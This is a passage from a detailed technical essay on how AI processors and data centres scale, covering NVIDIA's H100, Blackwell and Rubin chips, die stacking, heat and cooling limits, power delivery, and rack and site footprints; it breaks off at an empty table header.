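Manufacturers can also add silicon. Processors years ago reached the reticle limit, the largest area that can be printed in a single exposure, which is roughly 850 square millimetres. Large dies are also more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Ohara's *TSMCも次世代「CFET」の全貌を披露* (2026), with one defect per 10 square centimetres of wafer, only 53 of 93 dies measuring 20 by 30 millimetres would work. NVIDIA allows for defects by building spare circuits. The two dies of a Rubin processor appear to contain 248 processing blocks, of which 224 are switched on, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026).

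The reticle limit may shrink. The newest lithography machines, called High-NA, can print finer lines, but their lenses reduce the pattern twice as much in one direction, so each exposure covers half the area. TSMC does not use them in any of its processes up to 2029, mainly because of their cost. A company that adopts them will have to build large processors from more pieces.

Engineers join the pieces by placing them side by side on a base that carries the wiring between them. TSMC now makes these bases at 5.5 reticle areas and plans 14 for 2028, enough for about 10 large processor dies (Rubin has two) and 20 stacks of HBM. In 2029, it expects to offer a system of 40 reticle areas, or 34,000 square millimetres, nearly half the surface of a 300-millimetre wafer, though TSMC (2025) had scheduled its wafer-sized system for 2027. Lockwood lists NVIDIA's plan for Rubin Ultra as having four reticle-sized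 dies and twice Rubin's speed, but HWCooling cites unofficial reports that NVIDIA cancelled a four-die package for technical reasons. If those reports are right, the plan for a terabyte of HBM in one package is also in doubt.

A larger package has no more transistors per square millimetre than a smaller one. Ten dies of 800 square millimetres would cover about two-thirds of the 14-reticle base, and the memory would take up most of the rest. The whole machine can still become more compact, because dies in the same package don't need separate circuit boards and connectors, which take up far more of a rack than the silicon does.

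Bonding one die on top of another gives two layers of transistors, which doubles the number above each square millimetre of the package. That is a larger gain than all the shrinking TSMC has announced from N2 to A13. N2 allows copper connections between stacked dies at a spacing of 4.5 micrometres, or about 49,000 per square millimetre, four times the 12,000 that Wong and his colleagues gave for connections between processor and memory. TSMC plans to stack one A14 die on another from 2029, with 1.8 times as many connections per area as between two N2 dies.

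There is plenty of vertical room for stacking, because the transistors and wiring occupy only the top few micrometres of a 775-micrometre-thick processor die. The rest is plain silicon, which stiffens the die and conducts heat. If processors could be as thin as the 50-micrometre dies in HBM, 15 of them would fit in the height of one current die, but heat is the obstacle to stacking them.

| Method | Gain | Expected | Effect |
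|---|---|---|---|
| Power from the back (A16) | 1.07–1.10 times | 2026–2027 | Denser |
| Smaller cells (N2 to A13) | 1.28 times | 2029 | Denser |
| CFET | 1.4–2 times for logic | Early 2030s | Denser |
| Two stacked processor dies | 2 times per area of package | 2029 | Denser |
| Package of 14 reticle areas instead of 5.5 | 2.5 times | 2028 | Larger |
| Wafer-sized system instead of 5.5 reticle areas | 7 times | 2029 | Larger |

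### Where NVIDIA's gains came from

NVIDIA's last three generations of AI processor make it possible to separate these effects. The H100 (2022) has one die, while Blackwell (2024) and Rubin (2026) each have two.

| | H100 | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 80 billion | 208 billion | 336 billion |
| Area of processor dies | 814 mm² | About 1,600 mm² | About 1,600 mm² |
| Transistors per mm² | 98 million | 130 million | 210 million |
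| 16-bit FLOP/s | 1×10¹⁵ | 2.5×10¹⁵ | 4×10¹⁵ |
| 8-bit FLOP/s | 2×10¹⁵ | 5×10¹⁵ | 17.5×10¹⁵ |
| 4-bit FLOP/s | No 4-bit mode | 10×10¹⁵ | 35×10¹⁵ |
| Power | 700 W | About 1,200 W | 1,800–2,300 W |

These speeds don't count skipped operations, though advertised speeds often do. NVIDIA also advertises 50×10¹⁵ FLOP/s for Rubin, which assumes the chip can skip part of the work because many of the numbers are zero. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) compared that figure with Blackwell's 10×10¹⁵ and reported a fivefold gain. Without the skipped operations, the gain is 3.5-fold.

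Each processor's top speed, at the shortest numbers it can handle, rose from 2×10¹⁵ to 35×10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a factor of nearly 18. It is the product of four factors:

FLOP/s = silicon area × transistors per area × 8-bit FLOP/s per transistor × gain from shorter numbers

| Factor | H100 to Blackwell | Blackwell to Rubin | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon area | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Transistors per area | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
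| 8-bit FLOP/s per transistor | 1.0 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Product | 5 | 3.5 | 17.7 |

Density therefore contributed about one of the four doublings. The gain in the first step, to Blackwell, came mostly from adding a second die and using numbers with fewer bits. Density mattered more in the second step, when NVIDIA moved to TSMC's 3-nanometre generation.

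The third factor also depends on precision, although it looks like better design. NVIDIA doubled the data each of Rubin's matrix units processes per clock cycle. According to valley.town's *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 2*, the number of processing blocks also rose from 160 to 224, a factor of 1.4. Together, these changes account for a factor of 2.8, and a faster clock could account for most of the remaining 1.25. But the 16-bit speed rose only 1.6 times, so the doubling per cycle can't have applied to 16-bit numbers. At that precision, a transistor in Rubin does slightly less arithmetic per second than one in the H100. Measured from a 16-bit baseline, shorter numbers and the circuits for them account for a factor of 4.4, about as much as the additional silicon and higher density combined.

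Power limits all four factors in the product, but it can't be a fifth because the others already include its effects. NVIDIA doesn't publish Rubin's power use. The range in the table comes from AgentWiki's *Nvidia Vera Rubin*, a weak source, although it fits Supermicro's plan, which allows about 3.1 kilowatts per processor for everything in the rack. If the range is right, power per package rose by a factor of 2.6 to 3.3, and operations per joule rose by a factor of 5 to 7 in each chip's shortest number format but only 1.2 to 1.6 at 16 bits. Limited to the H100's 700 watts, Rubin would probably run at a third to a half of its present speed.

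### How far shorter numbers can go

Chips process shorter numbers faster partly because they have fewer bits to move. Shorter numbers also need much smaller multipliers. A multiplier combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so halving the digits in both cuts the work to about a quarter. The circuits that add up the results shrink less, which limits the overall gain.

Four bits allow only 16 codes. In NVIDIA's format, they stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. To represent very large or very small values, the format adds an 8-bit scaling factor to every group of 16 numbers, so each number takes 4.5 bits. NVIDIA lists no shorter format for Rubin. If each halving of length doubled the speed again, going to 2 bits and then to 1 bit, the minimum, would quadruple it.

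Some models can use fewer than 4 bits per parameter. Researchers at Microsoft have trained language models in which every parameter is −1, 0 or 1, which takes about 1.6 bits. Multiplying a number by such a parameter only requires keeping it, replacing it with zero or changing its sign. But the activations, the intermediate values these models compute from the text, still used 8 bits each, so the hardware gains less than the reduction in parameter size.

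Programs that need high-precision numbers have hardly benefited. At 64 bits, which many scientific simulations use, Rubin runs at 33×10¹² FLOP/s, about a thousandth of its 4-bit speed and, according to HWCooling, slower than the H100's generation. Nobody knows how much precision a brain emulation would need, so its hardware might have to be much larger than estimates based on 4-bit speed suggest.

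TSMC's plans allow a rough forecast of a 2029 package for language models at 4 bits. It could have ten processor dies, compared with Rubin's two, and about 1.5 times as many transistors per square millimetre (1.15 for the move to N2 and 1.28 for the steps after it). The package would then have about 2.5 trillion transistors, seven times as many as Rubin, mostly because of its larger area. If N2 and A14 save as much power as TSMC promises, each transistor will use about half as much power as it does now at the same speed. The package would still draw 6 to 10 kilowatts, and the cooling would have to remove that heat from a square 11 centimetres wide.

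## How do heat and wiring limit how closely processors can be packed?

The package forecast for 2029 would spread its 6 to 10 kilowatts over about 80 square centimetres of processor silicon, or 75 to 125 watts per square centimetre, which is no more than Rubin already produces. Widening a package adds cooling surface in proportion to the added heat, but stacking two processors that both run at full speed doubles the heat passing through the same area.

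### Why heat became the limit

For about thirty years, engineers could shrink transistors without raising the heat per unit of area. Robert Dennard of IBM explained why in the early 1970s. If engineers reduce every dimension of a transistor and its supply voltage to 0.7 of their previous values, its capacitance (the charge it takes up per volt) also falls to 0.7. The energy it takes to switch the transistor is proportional to CV², where C is the capacitance and V is the voltage, so the energy falls to 0.7³, or about 0.34. The smaller transistor can also switch 1.4 times as often, which brings its power to 0.49 of the old value, and its area falls to 0.49 too. Each square millimetre then holds twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, and gives off the same heat as before.

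This pattern, called Dennard scaling, ended in the mid-2000s because the voltage stopped falling. A transistor turns on at a threshold voltage, which has to fall along with the supply voltage to keep the transistor fast. But some electrons have enough thermal energy to cross a transistor that is off, and lowering the threshold by 60 to 100 millivolts lets about ten times as many through. Supply voltages fell from 5 volts to about 1, and have fallen little since. If the voltage stays the same while everything else follows Dennard scaling, power per area doubles with each generation. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (Aifer, Belateche and colleagues, 2025) traces today's higher power densities and limited clock speeds to the end of this voltage scaling.

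Chipmakers responded by holding clock speeds down. Today's fastest desktop processors run at less than twice the clock speed of the fastest in 2005. Designers also leave parts of a chip idle at any moment (called dark silicon) or fill the area with SRAM, which produces much less heat than logic.

The speed of a square centimetre of silicon now depends on two numbers:

operations per second per cm² = watts per cm² × operations per joule

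Frank and Edwards (2023), in *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, applied this reasoning to the semiconductor industry's roadmap, which projected that energy efficiency would only double between 2022 and 2037. Denser and faster transistors could in principle do 14.6 times as many operations per unit of area, but they would need about eight times the power. An H100 built this way would draw 5,600 watts instead of 700. To keep power constant, a 3.18-gigahertz clock would have to slow to 440 megahertz, which would reduce the gain in speed per unit of area from 14.6 times to 2.

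### How large can a solid block be?

A solid block of electronics can lose heat only through its surface. Take a cube with sides of L centimetres that produces p watts per cubic centimetre, and suppose the cooling can remove at most q watts per square centimetre from each of its six faces. The heat produced can't exceed the heat removed, so

p × L³ ≤ q × 6L², and therefore L ≤ 6q/p.

If the cube produces 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre (p) and cooling can remove 100 watts per square centimetre of its surface (q), it can be at most 0.6 centimetres wide and would produce 216 watts in total at that width. A cube twice as wide would produce eight times the heat but have only four times the surface area.

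*DeepStack* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Rubin sustains at least 134 watts per square centimetre in production, about 17 times the heat flux of an electric hotplate. The die is 775 micrometres thick, so it produces about 1,700 watts per cubic centimetre.

Thinner dies don't help. If the cooling can barely remove the heat from one layer of processors, q equals p times the thickness of a layer, and the formula gives a cube six layers high, however thin the layers are. With dies 50 micrometres thick, the cube would be 0.3 millimetres wide.

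A flat slab avoids part of the problem because heat limits its thickness but not its width. If cooled on both sides, it can be up to 2q/p thick, or 2 millimetres with the same numbers. Today's processors are flat slabs cooled on one side.

### Channels inside the block

Coolant channels running through the block remove this limit, because every layer then has a cooled surface nearby. The block's size then depends on how much coolant can pass through it. NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* states that coolant enters its chips at 45 °C and leaves at roughly 55 °C. A cubic centimetre of water absorbs about 41 joules as it warms by those 10 degrees. If the channels take up a fraction f of the block and water flows straight through them at v centimetres per second, then

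L ≤ 41 × f × v / p.

Suppose water fills half the block and flows at 1 metre per second. A block that averages 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre can then be 2 centimetres wide instead of 0.6. At 5 metres per second, it can be 10 centimetres wide, which gives a one-litre computer that uses a megawatt. Pushing water that fast through gaps 0.1 millimetres wide would take roughly three atmospheres of pressure, which ordinary pumps can supply.

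Heat alone does not rule out a very dense block, if about half its volume is given over to cooling. Nobody has built one, and it would need pipes that deliver 24 litres of water a second, wires that cross the gaps between layers, and a power supply delivering more than a million amperes.

Real coolers take up a larger share of the space. *Highly energy-efficient manifold microchannel for cooling electronics* describes an experimental water-cooled chip from KAIST that is 880 micrometres thick, of which a processor's transistors and wiring would need only a few. A stack of such chips would have about 11 layers per centimetre, slightly fewer than a stack of today's unthinned dies. At Rubin's heat flux, the stack would still produce about 1,500 watts per cubic centimetre, not counting the volume of the pipes at the sides.

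### How much heat can a chip shed?

Most AI processors today are cooled by cold plates, which are metal blocks with coolant running through them. Several layers of packaging separate the plate from the silicon and hold heat in. Microsoft therefore etched channels about as wide as a human hair into the back of a chip, so that the coolant touches the silicon. The channels had to be deep enough not to clog but shallow enough not to weaken the chip. Bolgar's *AI chips are getting hotter* reports that in Microsoft's 2025 laboratory tests the channels removed heat up to three times better than cold plates and cut the maximum temperature rise in a graphics processor by 65 per cent. That reduction would let a chip produce about 2.9 times as much heat at the same maximum temperature, which is consistent with the first figure. The same improvement would allow Rubin to produce about 380 watts per square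 centimetre.

Other laboratories have reported much higher figures, but often with small chips or large rises in temperature. KAIST's chip shed 1,180 watts per square centimetre with a rise of 60 degrees, but it measured only 5 millimetres by 5 millimetres, according to Digital Today, so the total was about 295 watts. *Чипы научились охлаждать кипящим диэлектриком* (2026) reports that engineers at Peking University reached 1,570 watts per square centimetre by boiling a non-conducting liquid inside the silicon, but the chip warmed by almost 130 degrees. They have not yet tried the method on a commercial processor. *Two-Phase Boiling in a Replaceable Embedded Heat Sink* (Huo and Sun, 2025) reports 2,500 watts per square centimetre using boiling water on silicon carbide, which can work above 175 °C. Peking University has also announced a figure of 3,000, and both of these results were aimed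 at power electronics.

An AI package can't get that hot. Its DRAM should stay below 85 °C, because the charge in its capacitors leaks away faster at higher temperatures. If the coolant enters at 45 °C, the DRAM can be at most 40 degrees hotter than the coolant. The table estimates how much heat flux some of these coolers could remove within that limit, assuming that heat flux rises in proportion to the temperature difference, which is only loosely true of boiling. It includes two tests on packages closer to real products. One is from *Synergistic thermal management of heterogeneous 2.5D integration*, and the other is a TSMC test that removed 3,000 watts, according to 芮 in *AI資料中心的隱形戰場*.

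| Cooling | Temperature rise per W/cm² | Heat flux at a 40-degree rise |
|---|---|---|
| Channels in a multi-chip test package | 0.134–0.159 °C | 250–300 W/cm² |
| TSMC's channels in a package | Under 0.1 °C | Over 400 W/cm² |
| Boiling liquid in silicon (Peking University) | 0.083 °C | 480 W/cm² |
| Water in silicon (KAIST) | 0.051 °C | 790 W/cm² |

Better cooling might therefore allow two to six times Rubin's heat flux. The lower end is more likely for large chips, because coolant warms up as it crosses a chip and bubbles collect in long channels. On a chip of about 3 square centimetres, Xin, Tang and colleagues reached 267 watts per square centimetre by boiling the same liquid as the Peking engineers (*Flow boiling heat transfer in a lotus leaf-inspired microchannel heat sink*, 2026). Rubin is much larger, with 16 square centimetres of processor silicon.

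Engineers disagree about how soon such methods will be necessary. Sashi Majety of Microsoft told Bolgar that companies still relying heavily on traditional cold plates could be "stuck" within five years. CoolIT Systems (2026), which sells cold plates, has since announced one that removes 15 kilowatts, enough for the whole 2029 package. The company didn't give an area in the announcement, so it's unclear how much heat flux the plate can handle. 陳 reports in *散熱COOL算力／低壓冷媒兩相流冷板 揭開AI頂級算力封印* that Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute removes 2,400 watts from one chip by boiling a refrigerant inside a cold plate. Cold plates could well be enough as long as packages only get wider, but stacked processors would need better cooling.

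### The energy cost of distance

Spreading the chips out would make them easier to cool, but moving data between them would take more energy. To send a 1, a chip has to charge the whole wire that carries it. A millimetre of wire on a chip has a capacitance of about 0.2 picofarads in almost any process node, so charging it to 0.7 volts takes about 0.1 picojoules. Arithmetic takes little energy by comparison. Dividing Rubin's power by its 8-bit speed gives about 0.13 picojoules per operation, including all the data movement inside the processor.

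| Step | Energy |
|---|---|
| One 8-bit operation on Rubin | 0.13 picojoules |
| Moving a byte 1 millimetre across a chip | Up to 0.8 picojoules |
| Moving a byte 30 millimetres, the width of a large die | Up to 24 picojoules |
| Reading a byte from HBM | 24 picojoules |

The HBM figure follows from Ma and Patterson's 41 gigabytes per second per watt. Reading one byte from HBM takes as much energy as nearly 190 operations. When writing 20 tokens a second for one user, the reference language model would use about 490 watts to read its parameters and 5 watts to calculate with them.

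Shorter wires would save much of this energy, although reading the memory cells also takes some. *AI+HW 2035*, by Chen and colleagues, therefore calls for "computation immersed in memory", with the two stacked closely together, as part of a plan to make AI a thousand times more efficient in ten years.

Stacking also makes room for more wires. Memory placed beside a processor connects along its edges, and doubling a die's length and width quadruples its transistors but only doubles its edge. Memory stacked on top can connect anywhere on the die's surface, where about 1,100 connections fit in each square millimetre even at a fairly coarse spacing of 30 micrometres.

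### What happens when memory sits on the processor

Memory stacked on a processor heats up when the processor reads it. If the cooler sits on top, the processor's heat also warms the memory as it passes through. The joints between the dies resist this heat flow more than the silicon does. *Exploring the Efficiency of 3D-Stacked AI Chip Architecture for LLM Inference* (2026) models DRAM dies 30 micrometres thick, separated by 10 micrometres of filler that conducts heat 50 times worse than the dies. At 100 watts per square centimetre, each die would add 0.3 degrees and each joint 5 degrees.

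imec simulated HBM stacked directly on graphics processors during AI training. In the first version the processor reached 141.7 °C. The team brought this down to 70.8 °C, as Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec mitigates thermal bottleneck in 3D HBM on GPU architectures* (2025) reports. They removed the extra die at the base of each memory stack, merged DRAM dies, cooled the package from both sides and slowed the processor. Halving its clock speed made training 28 per cent slower, but the package still did more work per unit of area than one with the memory at the side.

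The processor also had to run slower in other simulations. *Exploring the Efficiency* limits its stacked chips to 70 watts per square centimetre, and Mo and colleagues found that their fastest designs stayed below 80, about 60 per cent of Rubin's figure. These designs still generated tokens 1.3 to 2.8 times as fast as processors with the same total silicon area but with memory beside them. Slower arithmetic matters little here because generating text depends mainly on reading memory. Training would gain less because it depends more on arithmetic.

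Faster memory eventually makes overheating worse. *A Full-Stack Performance Evaluation Infrastructure for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Accelerators* (2026) describes a design with 64 memory channels that reaches 110 °C even when its clock slows from 1 GHz to 0.1 GHz. The memory produces most of the heat in this design, so slowing the processor barely lowers the temperature.

In *Beyond HBM-on-GPU*, Chen, Lofrano and colleagues (2026) simulated another arrangement for imec, in which the DRAM dies stand on edge on top of the processor, like books on a shelf, with slabs of silicon, copper or diamond between them to carry heat upwards. With silicon slabs and a height of 3 millimetres, the peak temperature was 103 °C, compared with 122 °C for flat stacks of the same capacity.

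| Design, 5 mm high | Memory | Peak temperature |
|---|---|---|
| One DRAM die per diamond slab | 337 GB | 87 °C |
| One DRAM die per copper slab | 337 GB | 100 °C |
| Two DRAM dies per copper slab | 506 GB | 113 °C |
| Two thinner DRAM dies per copper slab | 674 GB | 119 °C |

Most of these designs would exceed 95 °C, which Mo and colleagues give as the absolute limit for DRAM. The slabs also take up space. If the processor covers 850 square millimetres, the versions with one die per slab store about 80 gigabytes per cubic centimetre, less than a quarter of the density of an ordinary HBM stack. In the simulations, the denser versions hardly improved training, because arithmetic had become the bottleneck. The researchers recommended the 3-millimetre design, which holds 202 gigabytes. That is less memory than Rubin has beside its two processor dies, but it would read at 59 terabytes per second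 instead of Rubin's 22. At HBM's present energy per byte, reading that fast would release 1.4 kilowatts in the memory alone, so the shorter wires would have to save a great deal of energy.

### Stacking processors and running them slowly

Stacked logic is harder to cool than stacked memory, but running the chips more slowly makes stacking more practical. A slower clock allows a lower voltage, and Mo and colleagues calculate that power then varies with the cube of the clock speed. A processor at half speed would need an eighth of the power, so eight layers at half speed would do four times the work of one layer at full speed and produce the same heat.

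In practice the gain is smaller because the voltage can't be halved. Transistors that normally run at 0.7 volts would be close to their threshold at 0.35, where small differences between them cause large differences in speed. Transistors also leak current however slow the clock is. Mo and colleagues put such constant losses at a tenth of a chip's rated power, and at that rate eight layers would use 80 per cent of the allowance before doing any work. Lower voltage would reduce the leakage.

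Published designs for stacked logic use little power. *From Buffers to Registers* (2026) proposes four layers of arithmetic circuits that together draw 13 watts, less than a hundredth of Rubin's power. It estimates a temperature of 83 °C in a room at 25 °C, but its own values for power and thermal resistance give only about 60 °C.

A taller stack of fast processors would need coolant between its layers. Ricardo Bianchini of Microsoft told Bolgar about a design in which liquid flows around small pillars between the chips. This design would leave less area for connections than bonding the dies face to face, and signals would have to travel farther.

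### Getting the current in

Low voltage keeps transistors cool but makes it harder to supply them with power, because the same power requires more current. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* gives Rubin's power rating as 2.3 kilowatts. At just under 1 volt, that requires more than 2,300 amperes, about as much as 150 household circuits can carry. The 2029 package would need 6,000 to 10,000 amperes.

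Such currents can't travel far without wasting too much power. To keep the loss to 5 per cent, the wiring's resistance must stay below about 22 millionths of an ohm. A copper bar with a cross-section of 1 square centimetre reaches that resistance at a length of 13 centimetres, which has to cover both the supply and return paths. Even if the rack receives its power at 800 volts, the circuits that convert it to the final voltage therefore have to sit within a few centimetres of the processor, where they take up space beside or under the package. In a stack, the current for the upper layers also has to pass through the lower ones, in copper columns that displace transistors and signal wires.

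### Power per litre: a rack and a brain

A human brain uses about 20 watts in 1.3 litres, or 15 watts per litre. 2CRSi's *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell* puts the power use of a rack of 72 Rubin processors at about 190 to 230 kilowatts. The rack has a volume of 1,656 litres, so it uses 115 to 139 watts per litre, around eight times as much as the brain.

| | Power | Volume | Watts per litre |
|---|---|---|---|
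| Brain | 20 W | 1.3 litres | 15 |
| Rubin rack | 190–230 kW | 1,656 litres | 115–139 |
| Rubin processor die | About 1.1 kW | 0.0006 litres | 1.7 million |

The rack's average is so much lower than the die's because the 144 processor dies together occupy less than a tenth of a litre.

The brain also relies on a coolant, blood. Tissue conducts heat poorly, and without blood flow the centre of a brain-sized sphere would be more than 20 degrees hotter than its surface. About three-quarters of a litre of blood passes through the brain every minute, and it needs to warm by only 0.4 degrees to carry away the brain's 20 watts of heat. Blood vessels take up about 4 per cent of the brain's volume, whereas water takes up half of the one-litre block, which would produce 65,000 times as much heat per litre.

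## How much space does a large AI installation take today?

A Rubin rack takes up 0.72 square metres of floor. Supermicro allots 5 megawatts to every 16 of these racks, so a one-gigawatt site would have 3,200 of them, and their bases would cover about a third of a football pitch. Yet the sites that Meta and OpenAI's partners have planned at this scale cover several square kilometres. Denser chips would barely shrink these sites, because computing equipment takes up so little of the land.

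### The rack

A Rubin rack weighs about 4,000 pounds, or 1.8 tonnes, according to The Decoder's *GTC 2026* (2026), slightly more than the same volume of water. It contains 1.3 million components, and its 5,000 copper cables total more than two miles in length. The load on the floor is about 2.5 tonnes per square metre, around ten times what engineers usually allow for in an office. Besides its 20.7 terabytes of HBM, the rack has up to 54 terabytes of slower memory attached to its general-purpose processors. By November 2026, Google, Microsoft and Oracle were running such racks in their cloud services, as Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports.

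Supermicro designs its cooling for 227 kilowatts per rack, more than five times what a rack of H100 processors uses.

| Generation | Power per rack | Processors per rack | Power per processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100) | About 40 kW | 32 | 1.3 kW |
| Blackwell | 120–150 kW | 72 | 1.7–2.1 kW |
| Rubin | About 227 kW | 72 | 3.2 kW |
| Rubin Ultra in the planned Kyber rack | 600 kW | 144 | 4.2 kW |

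The Hopper row assumes a rack of four NVIDIA servers, each with eight processors and using up to 10.2 kilowatts. From Hopper to Rubin, the number of processors per rack rose by a factor of 2.25 and the power per processor by a factor of about 2.5.

NVIDIA packs its racks this tightly mainly to keep the wires short. The processors in a rack exchange data over NVLink, a connection that lets them use one another's memory. NVLink runs on copper, and Ian Buck, who leads NVIDIA's data-centre business, told the trade publication DCD that copper works only for "a meter and a bit". Optical fibre reaches much farther, but converting signals between electricity and light takes power. NVIDIA once designed a system called Ranger that connected its processors by fibre. Half of its power went to the optics, and it never reached production.

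Better optics could therefore remove the main reason for making racks denser, and density could level off well before cooling or power limits it. Gilad Shainer, NVIDIA's head of networking, expects the distance copper can carry a signal to fall to almost nothing once the data rate per wire doubles again, after which every connection would be optical. Jensen Huang, then the company's chief executive, told DCD that he expected diminishing returns from joining more than 1,000 to 5,000 processors over NVLink, and that beyond that number "you don't have to rack it up as densely".

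### Liquid cooling and 800-volt supply

Blackwell racks lose more than 90 per cent of their heat to liquid but still need some fans, while Rubin racks have none. Cooling a 227-kilowatt rack with air that warms by 20 degrees would take nearly 10 cubic metres of air a second. This is equivalent to a wind of 25 kilometres an hour through the whole front of the rack, and the trays block most of that front. Water that warms by 10 degrees can carry the same heat at 5.5 litres a second, through a pipe about 6 centimetres wide. Without fans and tall metal fins, each tray of four processors fits into a single slot.

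Electrical supply is closer to its limit. The copper bar in GIGABYTE's *AI DLC Rack NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* can carry at most 5,000 amperes at 54 volts, or 270 kilowatts, and the rack needs 84 per cent of that. A 600-kilowatt rack would need more than 11,000 amperes at 54 volts, but 750 at 800 volts. The power lost in a conductor rises with the square of the current, so the higher voltage allows much thinner copper.

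Data centres now send alternating current to each rack at 415 or 480 volts, and power shelves inside the rack convert it to 54-volt direct current. NVIDIA plans to produce 800-volt direct current outside the computing rack and lower the voltage with smaller converters near the processors. Zuhair reports in *NVIDIA Unveils Development On ‘Kyber’ Rack-Scale Generation* that the same copper can then carry 150 per cent more power than with alternating current.

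Moving the power conversion equipment into another cabinet frees space in the computing rack. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, describes one such cabinet that the manufacturer APC displayed at an NVIDIA conference in March 2026. It had seven 110-kilowatt power shelves, enough for a 600-kilowatt rack with one shelf in reserve. The shelves, controls and circuit protection filled 33 slots, and five lithium-ion battery units took up additional space.

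According to Lockwood, the batteries are there more to handle rapid swings in demand than to cover power cuts. These swings occur when processors start and stop together during training, and they can damage electrical equipment upstream. NVIDIA states that Rubin racks smooth the fastest swings with capacitors that store 400 joules per processor. That comes to 28,800 joules per rack, enough to run it at full power for about an eighth of a second. Lee (2026), in *Nvidia Vera Rubin drives 800VDC, lifts BBU demand*, expects manufacturers to sell more and better battery units as 800-volt supply spreads.

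### Kyber's size and its names

NVIDIA introduced the Kyber rack in March 2025 as a 600-kilowatt machine for its Rubin Ultra processors, which sit on upright blades instead of flat trays. The rack needs a "sidecar", a second cabinet of the same size for power and cooling equipment. Blackwell racks need this equipment too, but many racks can share one set, so DCD estimates that each takes up only "one and a bit" racks' worth of floor space.

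The original Kyber system was to have 144 processor packages with four dies each, and NVIDIA called it NVL576 after the number of dies. In 2026 the company went back to counting packages, so some names now refer to different machines.

| Name | Meaning in 2025 | Meaning in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NVL72 | Blackwell rack with 72 packages | Also the Rubin rack with 72 packages |
| NVL144 | Rubin rack with 72 packages, or 144 dies | Kyber rack with 144 packages |
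| NVL576 | Kyber rack with 144 packages, or 576 dies | Eight linked racks with 72 packages each |

A Kyber rack and its sidecar would take up the space of two racks and hold 144 packages, the same number as two Rubin racks. The design would therefore save floor space only if each package held more silicon. That looks doubtful because the four-die package has reportedly been cancelled, which Schilling's *Probleme beim Packaging* attributes to packaging problems. If each package has only two dies, Kyber and its sidecar will contain no more processor silicon than two Rubin racks. They would still connect twice as many packages over copper, which was the main purpose of the design.

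The 600-kilowatt figure for Kyber is also uncertain. NVIDIA showed a new version in March 2026 without restating its power use, and Lockwood, who thought it had lost half its processors, wondered whether it was now a 300-kilowatt rack. But Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, count 144 packages in both versions, with 72 blades of two in the first and 36 blades of four in the second. At Rubin's 3.2 kilowatts per package, 144 packages would need about 450 kilowatts even if each had only two dies.

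In July 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber had been delayed by more than a year, to 2028. The cause was the midplane, an upright circuit board in the middle of the rack that connects the blades on either side, according to The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028*. This board replaces the two miles of cable in today's racks. SemiAnalysis described it as difficult to manufacture. The 2025 prototype rack had four midplanes, and Lockwood counted about 11,000 pins on each side of one of them. He worried that pins would bend when technicians pushed the blades in.

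SemiAnalysis also reported that NVIDIA had dropped its fallback, two current-style racks joined together, after cloud companies objected to the awkward layout. NVIDIA disputes the delay, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company's "road map is intact" (Asianet Newsable, *NVDA Stock Climbs Over 1%*). *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) reports that suppliers in Taiwan expected little effect on NVIDIA's longer-term plans. No public evidence had settled the question by early December 2026. If SemiAnalysis is right, installations built in 2027 will use racks about the size of today's.

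### Forty racks for sixteen

Processors need other equipment to work, so only 16 of the 40 racks in the smallest complete system that NVIDIA describes contain Rubin processors, 1,152 in all. GIGABYTE's *AI DLC POD NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* lists a smaller system with a similar ratio, 8 computing racks and 12 for "management".

NVIDIA rates the 40 racks at 60 exaflops, or 6×10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Nearly all of this is the advertised 4-bit speed of the Rubin processors, which includes operations the processors skip. Excluding skipped operations, the 16 Rubin racks reach about 40 exaflops at 4 bits and 20 at 8 bits.

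Four other types of rack make up the remaining 24. The first holds general-purpose processors, which provide environments for running the programs AI agents write or use. One such rack can run more than 22,500 of these environments at once. The second type stores users' caches, and the third connects the racks to one another. The fourth produces tokens quickly with 256 SRAM-only chips designed by Groq, which hold 500 megabytes each, according to Patel and colleagues. The reference language model would fill the SRAM in eight of these racks but only a twentieth of the HBM in one Rubin rack.

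If the aisles take up as much floor as the racks, the system covers about 58 square metres, the size of a small flat. Its 16 Rubin racks alone use 3.6 megawatts, so the power density is at least 63 kilowatts per square metre, a fifth of the density directly under a Rubin rack.

In October 2026 NVIDIA announced a design that puts complete Rubin systems into containers. Its partners would assemble and test the containers in a factory, then connect them at a prepared site in as little as 14 days instead of six months. The partners expect to deliver the first containers in early 2027. The containers include the racks, cabling and rack-level cooling, but the site still has to supply electricity and dispose of the heat.

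### From a hall to a gigawatt

The number of processors a gigawatt can power depends on how hard they run. A gigawatt supports about 230,000 at Supermicro's allowance and 400,000 in NVIDIA's plan. NVIDIA's figure leaves only 180 kilowatts per rack, which must also cover the site's cooling and networks. NVIDIA can install more racks because software keeps them below their maximum power and shifts power to those that need it. The Decoder reports that this allows up to 30 per cent more processors within the same power budget.

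OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, is one of the first of this size. In March 2025, its developer, Crusoe, announced plans for eight buildings with about 4 million square feet of floor space and 1.2 gigawatts of power. The site covers roughly 1,000 acres. Meta's Hyperion site in Richland Parish, Louisiana, covers 2,250 acres. Meta announced 4 million square feet of buildings there in 2024 and a capacity of more than 2 gigawatts soon afterwards, and has since said the campus could grow to 5 gigawatts. Microsoft said in 2025 that its Fairwater site in Wisconsin covers 315 acres, with 1.2 million square feet under roof, but did not state its power capacity.

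| Site | Power | Floor area | Land | Floor area as a share of land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
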